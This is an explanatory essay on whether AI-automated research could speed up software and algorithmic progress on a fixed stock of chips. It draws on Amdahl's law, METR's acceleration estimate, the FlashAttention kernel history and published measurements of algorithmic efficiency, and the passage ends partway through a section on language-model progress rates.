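# Can AI research speed up software improvement on existing chips, and how fast could it outpace human algorithm invention?

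## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

Computers get more work done when factories make more chips or better ones. Better software also gets more work out of existing chips, without new factories. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rely on both. People have done most of the inventing in software, lately with considerable help from AI systems. If AI systems took over much more of that inventing, software for existing chips might improve faster than people alone could improve it. Economists, AI researchers and AI companies disagree about whether it would, and how much faster.

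A better program can do the same job on the same chip with fewer operations. Suppose a computer has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 31. The obvious program adds them one after another, which takes 30 additions. A schoolbook formula gives the same answer, 496, in three operations: add 1 to 31, multiply the result by 31, and halve it. That is a tenth as many operations. For the numbers from 1 to 3,001, the obvious program needs 3,000 additions and the formula still needs three operations, a thousandth as many. The saving from a better method can therefore depend heavily on the size of the job, a complication that AI researchers also face.

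### Three sources of progress

The most familiar way to get more from computers is to buy more chips or wait for ones that do more arithmetic per second.

A second way is to write code that uses a chip more fully. Every chip has a peak arithmetic rate, and programs usually fall short of it, often because the arithmetic units sit idle while data travels from memory. A program's utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves. Programmers raise it with hardware-aware software, meaning programs designed around the memory, data paths and arithmetic units of a particular chip. Much of that work goes into kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A better kernel may do the same number of operations as the old one but finish sooner.

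The summing formula belongs to a third kind of progress, algorithms that need fewer operations in the first place. The two kinds of software gain have very different room to grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that models AI systems improving AI, point out that a kernel running at 50 per cent efficiency can at best double, whereas some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. By their account, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. (A measure in hours lumps better-fitted code together with better algorithms, so the figure is not a pure count of operations saved.)

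The research organisation Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses "software" to mean nearly everything in AI except the hardware: the structure of the model, the training method, the choice of data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding", the surrounding code that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Some software improvements achieve an existing result with less computation, while others produce something new and are much harder to measure. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations and giving it a simple interface, and it makes little sense to ask how many operations that saved.

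### The terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, or the capacity to perform them. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed result, so a method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a chosen baseline. If a company has four times last year's compute and a method that needs a third as much compute for the same result, it has twelve times last year's effective compute. This multiplication is valid only if the new method saves two thirds of the compute at every size of job. The summing formula saves a different fraction at different sizes, and some advances in AI training seem to as well. A gain whose size changes with the amount of compute is called a scale-dependent gain.

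When an improvement makes the result itself better, as with ChatGPT, researchers measure its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit. If a new technique raises a model's test score, and the developer could have had the same rise by training the old way with five times the compute, the gain is five. Forethought cites an analysis of techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, in which single innovations often had gains above five in particular domains and occasionally near 100. Multiplying these gains together would not measure overall progress, because a technique with a gain of five on mathematics problems may not help with translation at all.

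Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, rather than to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10 per cent to final training runs. An algorithm that reduces the compute each experiment needs lets researchers test more ideas on the same chips, as well as lowering the cost of a product.

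The research loop is the cycle in which AI systems improve algorithms and the better algorithms produce AI systems that do more research. The research speed-up is the pace of progress with AI help divided by the pace without it.

### The argument and what would count against it

Forethought argues that software improvements alone might drive very fast AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. This is a reply to sceptics of runaway AI progress, who have often objected that somebody still has to design and build the chips, however clever the AI is. Forethought's argument has four premises.

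1. Better software acts like extra chips.
2. A shortage of human researchers limits how fast people can invent it.
3. AI systems can supply the research effort that people now supply.
4. The added effort becomes faster progress.

The safest of these assumptions seems to be that better software acts like extra chips, and for the summing formula it is plainly true. It would be doubtful if new algorithms helped only while training runs kept growing. There is some evidence for this, since Cunningham and colleagues accept a finding by Gundlach and co-workers that algorithmic progress in AI has so far favoured large scales. In the extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually gain nothing from a better algorithm until it had enough compute to use it. Separately, the researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in training data. If he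 is right, "extra chips" poorly describes what companies have been gaining.

It is hard to judge whether a shortage of researchers limits progress. Current estimates do not clearly show that human invention is slower than chip production, as people sometimes claim. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling every year as their working figure for both algorithmic efficiency and experiment compute. But researchers could be the scarce input however fast invention proceeds. A direct test would be to double a company's researchers, leave its compute unchanged and see whether progress sped up. If it did not, compute was the real limit, and adding many artificial researchers would help little. Past growth cannot settle the question because the two inputs have increased together. Staff at the leading companies grew roughly two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total supply of AI chips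 has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. As an easier alternative to the experiment, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, with twice the compute, and with both.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an opinion piece (Salvaggio, 2026), describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that counts against the idea that AI systems could supply the effort. The experimenters took research questions from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but not yet published, and gave them to AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at the research, ignoring feedback and persisting with approaches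 that had plainly failed.

Those agents worked alone, but the results differ when people are in charge. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR credited AI with most of the acceleration, mainly as an assistant to researchers who remained in control. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check that attribution. An assistant that makes researchers faster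 also does not yet meet the strong form of the argument, which requires systems that could replace any research worker who does the job remotely.

If research effort rose severalfold while algorithmic efficiency kept improving at its old rate, that would undermine the claim that added effort speeds up progress. This could happen because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work to find, because experiments have to wait for chips, or because AI speeds up only part of the work. An exact formula describes the last case.

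### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s some computer designers wanted to make computers faster by joining many processors together. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that this would gain less speed than they hoped. About 40 per cent of the instructions in typical programs managed data, and this housekeeping seemed to run only in sequence, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought special-purpose machines might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. The housekeeping alone would then limit the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

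His paper contains no equations, but the reasoning reduces to one. Let a job take one unit of time, let f be the share of that time which an improvement affects, and let s be the factor by which it speeds that share up. The untouched part still takes 1 − f. The improved part now takes f/s. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half the work goes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so it runs 1.8 times faster. Raising s further helps very little, because the other half of the work still takes half the original time. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, describe a program that spends 75 per cent of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times faster.

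| Share of work sped up (f) | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The same arithmetic applies to a research team. Suppose people spend half of a project writing code and the other half waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI agents write the code ten times faster, the project still takes a little over half as long as before.

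METR's figures show a similar gap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet the models' benchmark scores rose at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. Putting 12 and 1.9 into the formula gives f of about 0.52, which would mean AI had sped up roughly half of the work. That estimate is unreliable because the 12 is self-reported and concerns a recent model, the 1.9 covers a whole year, and benchmark growth is at best a loose proxy for research output. Still, AI can make individuals far more productive while speeding up overall progress only modestly.

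The law assumes a fixed job, but a research team can change the job by running many more of the analyses that have become fast and fewer of the tasks that remain slow. The slow parts may also speed up, since Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Amdahl himself was hopeful about the bottlenecks in single processors. He granted that it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome them, but his advice was to "keep the faith" because engineers had overcome one obstacle after another in the past.

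### Why automation need not mean acceleration

An older version of the argument includes no such obstacles. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

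Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's conclusion and dispute the word "unquestionably". A company that replaced all its researchers with AI systems might find its algorithms improving ten times as fast, but that would be a one-time jump in pace. They call acceleration self-sustaining if the pace keeps rising while human labour and compute stay fixed. This requires each improvement to raise the company's research ability by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next one. If it raises research ability by less, the fully automated company starts out fast and then slows down.

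Acceleration does not strictly require full automation either. The definition holds human labour constant, but not necessarily at zero, so a strong enough loop could begin to accelerate while people still did part of the research.

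## How a program is fitted to a chip

A company that cannot get more chips can still use the ones it has more fully. Programs often leave a chip's arithmetic units idle until data arrives, because the speed of those units has grown much faster than the speed of memory.

### Arithmetic units and memories

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, is a well-documented example. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a kind of chip first developed for computer graphics and now used to train and run AI models. It has 132 identical processors that work in parallel, each with several kinds of arithmetic unit. The most powerful are the tensor cores, which only multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Other units do ordinary additions and multiplications, and a few special ones compute functions such as exponentials.

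NVIDIA (2024) lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication with 2-byte numbers. That figure applies to "sparse" matrices, where many entries are zero and the chip can skip them. According to a note in the data sheet, the rate without sparsity is half that, or about 989 trillion.

The numbers have to reach the tensor cores first. They start in a large main memory outside the processors and pass through smaller and faster memories on the way. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, give these sizes and speeds for the H100:

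| Memory | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Cache that all processors share | 50 MB | 12 TB/s |
| Fast memory inside each processor | 228 KB each, about 30 MB in total | 31 TB/s in total |

Main memory delivers about 1.7 trillion 2-byte numbers a second. In the time it takes to deliver one, the tensor cores can do about 590 operations. A program that fetches a number, uses it once and fetches another therefore leaves the tensor cores idle nearly all the time. To keep them busy, the program has to bring a batch of numbers into fast memory and use each number hundreds of times before replacing it.

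### The roofline formula

A kernel, the small program for a single operation, loads its inputs from main memory, calculates, and writes the result back. Its arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published a simple way to turn that ratio into a speed limit, the roofline model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, use it to score kernels. In words, the formula is:

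attainable rate = min(peak rate, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can move per second. It limits a program's speed at low intensity (few operations per byte moved), while the arithmetic units limit it at high intensity. On the H100, the limit switches at about 295 operations per byte, which is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

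Adding two long lists of 2-byte numbers is far below that point. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so the kernel moves six bytes per operation and can reach at most 0.06 per cent of the chip's peak. Programming the addition itself more cleverly would make no difference. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes 137 billion operations on about 100 MB of data, or about 1,365 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units limit its speed.

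The formula is optimistic because it assumes the chip moves data and calculates at the same time without either delaying the other. Real kernels only partly achieve this.

### Attention, step by step

Language models spend much of their time on an operation called attention, which relates each part of a text to the other parts. Yang and colleagues at Alibaba recorded the activity of GPUs and similar chips that were serving users. Of the 30 operations in their benchmark, one attention operation accounted for 36 per cent of the time.

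A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with every token's key to get a score for each pair. A function called softmax takes the exponential of each of the token's scores and divides it by the sum of those exponentials, which gives weights that add up to one. The result for that token is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. A model runs many copies of this process, called heads, in parallel.

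In an example with one head and a text of 8,192 tokens, each token's query, key and value are lists of 128 numbers (128 is the "head dimension"). At 2 bytes per number, the queries, keys and values each form a matrix of only 2 MB. The scores form an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which takes up 134 MB and is too big for any of the fast memories in the table.

Nearly all the arithmetic is in two matrix multiplications, one to get the scores and one to average the values. Shah and colleagues count the operations as 4 × tokens² × head dimension, which here comes to 34.4 billion. At 989 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic takes about 35 microseconds.

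The standard program, as Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *FlashAttention*, works in three stages:

1. It computes the scores and writes them to main memory.
2. It reads the scores back, applies softmax and writes the weights to main memory.
3. It reads the weights back and multiplies them by the values.

The program thus moves a 134 MB matrix to or from main memory four times. That is 537 MB, which takes about 160 microseconds at 3.35 TB/s. The queries, keys, values and final output add only 8 MB, or 2.5 microseconds. The program does about 63 operations per byte moved, so by the roofline formula it can reach at most 211 trillion operations a second, 21 per cent of the peak.

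### Tiling

The scores are only an intermediate result, so the program does not need to keep them. FlashAttention, a program by Dao and colleagues, cuts the matrices into tiles small enough for the fast memory inside a processor. It loads a tile of queries and a tile of keys and values, computes their scores, uses the scores immediately and discards them. The full matrix of scores is therefore never stored in main memory.

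Softmax makes this harder because it divides by the sum of a whole row, and the program processes only part of the row at a time. The program therefore keeps a running sum and corrects it as it goes. Suppose a row has the scores 2, 1, 4 and 3, and each tile holds two of them. This example uses powers of 2 in place of exponentials. Before taking powers, the program subtracts the largest score so far, which keeps the results from getting too large for the number format. In the first tile the largest score is 2, so the powers are 1 and 0.5, and their sum is 1.5. In the second tile the largest score is 4, so the program multiplies the old sum by 2^(2 − 4), or a quarter, to put it on the new scale. That gives 0.375. Adding the new powers, again 1 and 0.5, gives 1.875, the same sum as processing all four scores at once. The program corrects its running average of the values in the same way, so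 the method involves no approximation.

In the example, tiling leaves about 8 MB that must pass through main memory. The program reads the keys and values many times, but at 4 MB they fit easily in the shared cache. Arithmetic now limits the speed, and the time could in principle fall from about 160 microseconds to 35.

Dao and colleagues measured the effect on the A100, the H100's predecessor, using the attention operation of a version of GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention did more arithmetic than the standard program, 75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion, because in training it recomputes scores that the standard program stores. But it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. They also proved that no exact method can need fundamentally fewer transfers at every size of fast memory, so later versions had to gain speed in other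 ways.

### From FlashAttention to FlashAttention-4

The first version of FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40 per cent of the A100's peak speed, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80 to 90 per cent (Dao, 2023, *FlashAttention-2*). Some of the loss came from arithmetic that tensor cores cannot do. The A100 does 312 trillion matrix operations a second but only 19.5 trillion of other kinds, so one of the others takes as long as 16 matrix operations. FlashAttention-2 removes some of these slower operations, for instance by leaving a division in softmax until the end. The first version also gave each head to one processor, which left many of the A100's 108 processors idle when a job had only a few long texts. FlashAttention-2 spreads each head over many processors. It also divides the work inside each processor differently, so that fewer partial results have to go through that processor's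 fast memory.

Dao then trained whole models with it. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and texts of about 8,000 tokens, each chip ran at 72 trillion operations a second without FlashAttention, 170 trillion with the first version and 220 trillion with the second. With texts of about 2,000 tokens, the rates were 142, 189 and 196 trillion. The second version was thus about 3 times as fast as training without FlashAttention on the long texts, and 1.4 times as fast on the short ones. This fits Amdahl's law, because attention is a smaller share of the work when texts are short.

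On the H100, the same code reached at most 335 trillion operations a second, about a third of the chip's peak. It used none of the H100's new instructions, which let a processor load data, multiply matrices and do other arithmetic at the same time. Dao guessed that using them would make the code another 1.5 to 2 times faster, and a year later Shah and colleagues reported a speedup of that size with FlashAttention-3.

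Much of the work on FlashAttention-3 went into exponentials. The H100 can compute 3.9 trillion special functions, such as exponentials, a second, roughly 1/256 of its rate for matrix operations. With a head dimension of 128, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplication. If a program did the two in turn, the tensor cores, which multiply the matrices, would be idle for a third of the time. FlashAttention-3 has two groups of threads (parallel strands of a program) alternate, so that one group computes softmax, the step that uses exponentials, while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this alone raised the rate from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion.

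The next chip, the B200, made the imbalance worse. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that it more than doubles the matrix rate, to 2,250 trillion operations a second, but that each of its processors computes no more exponentials per clock cycle than before and reads no more from its fast memory. Applying the roofline idea to each unit separately shows that main memory, the original problem, is no longer the tightest limit. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, matrix multiplication and exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles. In the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the model, multiplication takes 2,560 cycles and traffic with the fast memory takes 3,328.

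FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials on the ordinary multiply-and-add units, using a polynomial approximation. The polynomial's error is about 600 times that of the special unit, but rounding either result to a 2-byte number introduces a much larger error, so the rounded results are almost indistinguishable. The program also skips the correction of the running sum unless the largest score has risen substantially. In the backward pass, it uses a new feature of the B200 that lets two processors share inputs, which cuts the cycle count from 3,328 to 2,688.

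| Program | Chip | Peak, trillion operations a second | Share of peak reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 312 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2, unchanged | H100 | 989 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | up to 71% |

The upper figures are best cases. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) rearranged the softmax arithmetic again and gained an average of 7.3 per cent over FlashAttention-4 on the same chip, although one of the four types of job they tested became slightly slower. That gain is useful at the scale of a data centre, but much smaller than the doubling that FlashAttention-2 brought.

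### Why a new chip needs new code

The table shows that utilisation fell by about half when FlashAttention-2 moved to the H100. FlashAttention-3 does not run at all on the next chip, the B200, because it relies on H100 matrix instructions that NVIDIA did not carry over.

Old code that runs on a new chip may still suit it badly. By the roofline formula, the fastest A100 needs about 156 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy, and the H100 needs 295. A kernel that does 200 operations per byte is therefore limited by arithmetic on the A100 and by memory bandwidth on the H100, so an engineer would have to improve a different part of it. A newer chip can also ease a bottleneck that earlier code was written to work around. The B300, a variant of the B200, computes exponentials twice as fast per clock cycle as the B200, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on attention kernels for both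 chips. The polynomial that FlashAttention-4 uses to compute exponentials is probably worth much less on the B300.

Chips of the same generation can differ too. NVIDIA sells consumer and data-centre versions of Blackwell, the design family that includes the B200. *MpFA* (2026), which presents attention kernels for the data-centre version, explains that this version feeds its tensor cores through an extra on-chip memory. Kernels for the consumer version do not use that memory, so they cannot reach the full speed of the larger data-centre chip.

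Some of the work carries over, since all four versions use tiling and the running sum. Zadouri and colleagues also start the longest pieces of work first, so that no processor is left finishing a long piece alone. This helps on older chips too, and raised speed by 4 to 14 per cent on the H200, a close relative of the H100. Better tools make the rest faster to redo. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language based on Python, and one of its kernels compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for the FlashAttention-3 equivalent, so an engineer can try many more variants in a day.

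A company that keeps the same chips does not have to refit its programs, and its engineers can keep refining code that already suits those chips. But the chips set a fixed limit on how much the engineers can improve it.

### The limit on better fitting

Better fitting can make a program that runs at a share u of the chip's peak rate at most 1/u times as fast. At 40 per cent utilisation, the limit is a factor of 2.5. At the 75 per cent that FlashAttention-3 reached, it is 1.33. The gain for a whole model is smaller because attention is only part of the work. If attention took 36 per cent of a job's time and ran at 75 per cent of the peak, raising it to the peak would speed up the whole job by about 10 per cent.

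People sometimes cite far larger gains from tuning. In the best-known example, from *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020), Charles Leiserson and his co-authors multiplied two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an ordinary server with 18 processor cores. A simple program in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, took about seven hours. The same program was 11 times as fast in Java and 47 times as fast in C, a language closer to the processor's own instructions. Using all the cores made it 366 times as fast as the Python program, and splitting the matrices into blocks that fit in the fast memory made it about 6,700 times as fast. Finally, instructions that handle several numbers at once cut the time to 0.41 seconds, about 60,000 times as fast as the Python program. Every version did essentially the same 137 billion operations.

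The factor was so large because the Python program used almost none of the machine's capacity. The final version ran at about 40 per cent of the peak, so at most another factor of 2.5 remained. AI companies' main programs start much nearer the limit than the Python program did. Even without FlashAttention, Dao's 1.3-billion-parameter model trained at 23 per cent of the A100's peak on long texts and 46 per cent on short ones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* that the matrix multiplications in one kernel written by AI agents for the B200 already kept the processors 95 to 97 per cent busy on long inputs. A company may still have a carelessly written program that could run a thousand times faster, but that program is unlikely to use much of the company's compute.

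Engineers can raise the limit by storing each number in fewer bytes. Going from 2-byte to 1-byte numbers doubles the H100's peak to about 1,979 trillion operations a second and raises FlashAttention-3's speed from 740 trillion to nearly 1,200 trillion. But it also makes the results less accurate. In a test with some deliberately extreme inputs, FlashAttention-3's error was almost 50 times as large with 1-byte numbers as with 2-byte numbers, even after Shah and colleagues had taken steps to reduce it.

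The 1/u limit does not apply to an algorithm that needs fewer operations. FlashAttention-2 includes a small example. Models that write text from left to right ignore the scores between a token and the tokens after it, which make up about half the matrix. FlashAttention-2 skips most of that half and runs 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Utilisation is a poor guide to such savings, since a program can keep a chip fully busy with unnecessary work. Dao's utilisation figures for whole models also overstate how busy the chips were, because they follow a common convention that counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them.

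In the example with 8,192 tokens, perfectly fitted code for the usual method takes 35 microseconds. A method that gave the same output with a tenth of the operations would cut the arithmetic to 3.5 microseconds. Reducing the operations further would soon stop saving time, because moving the inputs and output takes 2.5 microseconds regardless of the number of operations.

Such a method would also need to be fitted to the chip. By 2022 researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention, including some in which the number of operations grew in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Dao and colleagues observed that many of these ran no faster than standard attention, because their designers had counted operations and given little thought to memory. When Dao and colleagues combined tiling with an approximate method that skips whole blocks of scores, the result ran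 two to four times as fast as FlashAttention.

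## Whether algorithms are invented more slowly than chips are made

Better-fitted code can at most bring a chip up to its peak rate, so a company with a fixed stock of chips needs new algorithms for any large gain. People who want AI systems to take over research often assume that humans invent algorithms more slowly than factories make chips. That assumption combines three claims that can be checked separately: that a new algorithm takes longer than a new chip to come into use, that algorithms improve less each year than hardware does, and that new chips come out before there is software suited to them.

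The claim about coming into use is mostly false. The claim about new chips waiting is true, but the losses are fairly small. The yearly rates are harder to compare. AI algorithms have improved faster than chips have become cheaper, but perhaps no faster than companies have accumulated chips.

### From an idea to its use

A factory for advanced chips takes years to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020, began building it in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. TSMC finished its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, faster, starting construction in April 2022 and volume production at the end of 2024.

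Designing a chip takes time too. Google's engineers took 15 months to design, build and install their first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks, and they presented this as fast. The chip entered the company's data centres in 2015. NVIDIA has announced a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years: the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 in March 2024.

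Unlike a new chip, a new algorithm needs no factory. A better training algorithm can go straight into a company's next training run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, and a more efficient way of running models lowers costs immediately. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model by January 2025, apparently with less training compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

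Training costs can also fall quickly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a contest to train an image classifier to a set accuracy as cheaply as possible, in which the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Part of the saving came from cheaper cloud computing, better chips and higher utilisation rather than better algorithms.

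Some published algorithms never come into use. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a way to multiply matrices that needs fewer operations once the matrices are large enough. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson wrote that they knew of no working implementation of this method or its successors, because the overhead is too large at practical sizes.

These examples measure time from publication, so they leave out the time it took someone to have the idea, which can be the longest part. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a neural network from 1989 and, in 2022, added techniques invented since then. Its error rate fell by more than half with no extra data or compute. Those techniques would have worked on the computers of 1989, but nobody had thought of them or put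 them together. So an algorithm can take a long time to invent even if people adopt it quickly afterwards.

### Rates for ordinary algorithms

The best-known comparison of yearly rates is Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She collected records of progress in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes scheduling) and machine learning. Where the records mixed hardware and software, she subtracted a rough estimate of the hardware's share from the total progress.

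She concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year over three decades, again with about half from hardware.

Other results in her collection are far from that average. Programs in logic-solving contests improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, corresponds to about 41 per cent a year. Some programs for mixed-integer optimisation, which businesses use for planning, roughly doubled in speed every year.

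Hernandez and Brown followed up the optimisation example with a benchmark of 1,892 problems that Robert Bixby had assembled. On fixed hardware, optimisation programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, which compounds to a factor of several hundred thousand. Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500 over the same period. Bixby ran Gurobi, which sells such a program, so he had a reason to show large gains. However, his test stopped any program after 30,000 seconds, which made the oldest programs look faster than they were and understated the improvement.

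Grace warned that people tend to report on fields where progress is fast and easy to measure, so her figures are probably optimistic. Thorsten Koch and co-workers (2022) ran old optimisation programs on new computers and new programs on old computers, so they did not have to estimate the hardware's share. Erdil and Besiroglu report that these tests showed computers had become about 20 times as fast, while algorithms had improved less than that for linear problems (about 9-fold) and more for mixed-integer ones (about 50-fold).

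To avoid picking favourable examples, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They found 113 "families" of algorithms, each consisting of the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if it reduced how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because a new method made a previously hopeless problem solvable.

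The results depend heavily on the size of the problem:

| Size of the problem | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items. For most textbook problems, then, chips have improved faster than algorithms.

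That does not necessarily mean people invented algorithms slowly. Some families already have a method that mathematicians have proved optimal, so more researchers could not improve it. Others may simply have received little attention. Researchers improved 34 per cent of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, but Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether researchers had run out of possible improvements, used up the easy ones or moved on to approximate methods.

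Algorithms also improved less steadily than the yearly averages make it look. A family had on average only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so most had long periods of no progress and then a jump. For example, one algorithm for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum made the task a million times faster for a list of a million numbers. Hardware improved much more smoothly. Grace's curves for software are also fairly smooth, probably because each combines many small changes to a program or results on many problems.

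Sherry and Thompson included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. When developers train an AI model, they look for one that performs well, but they have no way to prove that it is the best possible. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about AI.

### Rates for image recognition

Hernandez and Brown measured AI progress by the compute that later neural networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off a wave of interest in the field. Given five guesses, AlexNet correctly named the object in a photograph 79.1 per cent of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained each later network only until it reached that score, and counted the operations used.

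By 2019, the best network could be trained to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 44 times less compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Algorithmic efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made the original training 11 times cheaper over the same seven years.

The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30.

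Erdil and Besiroglu raised a more basic objection, that the estimated pace depends on which score one picks. An old network can reach an easy score with only a little extra compute, so newer algorithms seem to save little. But it might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, which makes the saving look enormous. They calculated that the choice of score could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten.

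They instead fitted a statistical model to about a hundred networks to estimate how accuracy depended on compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 4 to 25 months, includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. At the slow end of that interval, algorithms would improve no faster than chips do under Moore's law. Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes about 45 per cent of progress in image recognition to more compute, 45 per cent to better algorithms and 10 per cent to more data.

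### Rates for language models

Estimates for language models vary much more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems doing AI research, identifies this rate as the input on which existing estimates differ most.

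Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and co-workers (2024) produced the usual low figure, estimating that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Epoch AI's list of estimates includes a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests.

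Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a newer method that also captures some post-training. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score it publishes for each model.

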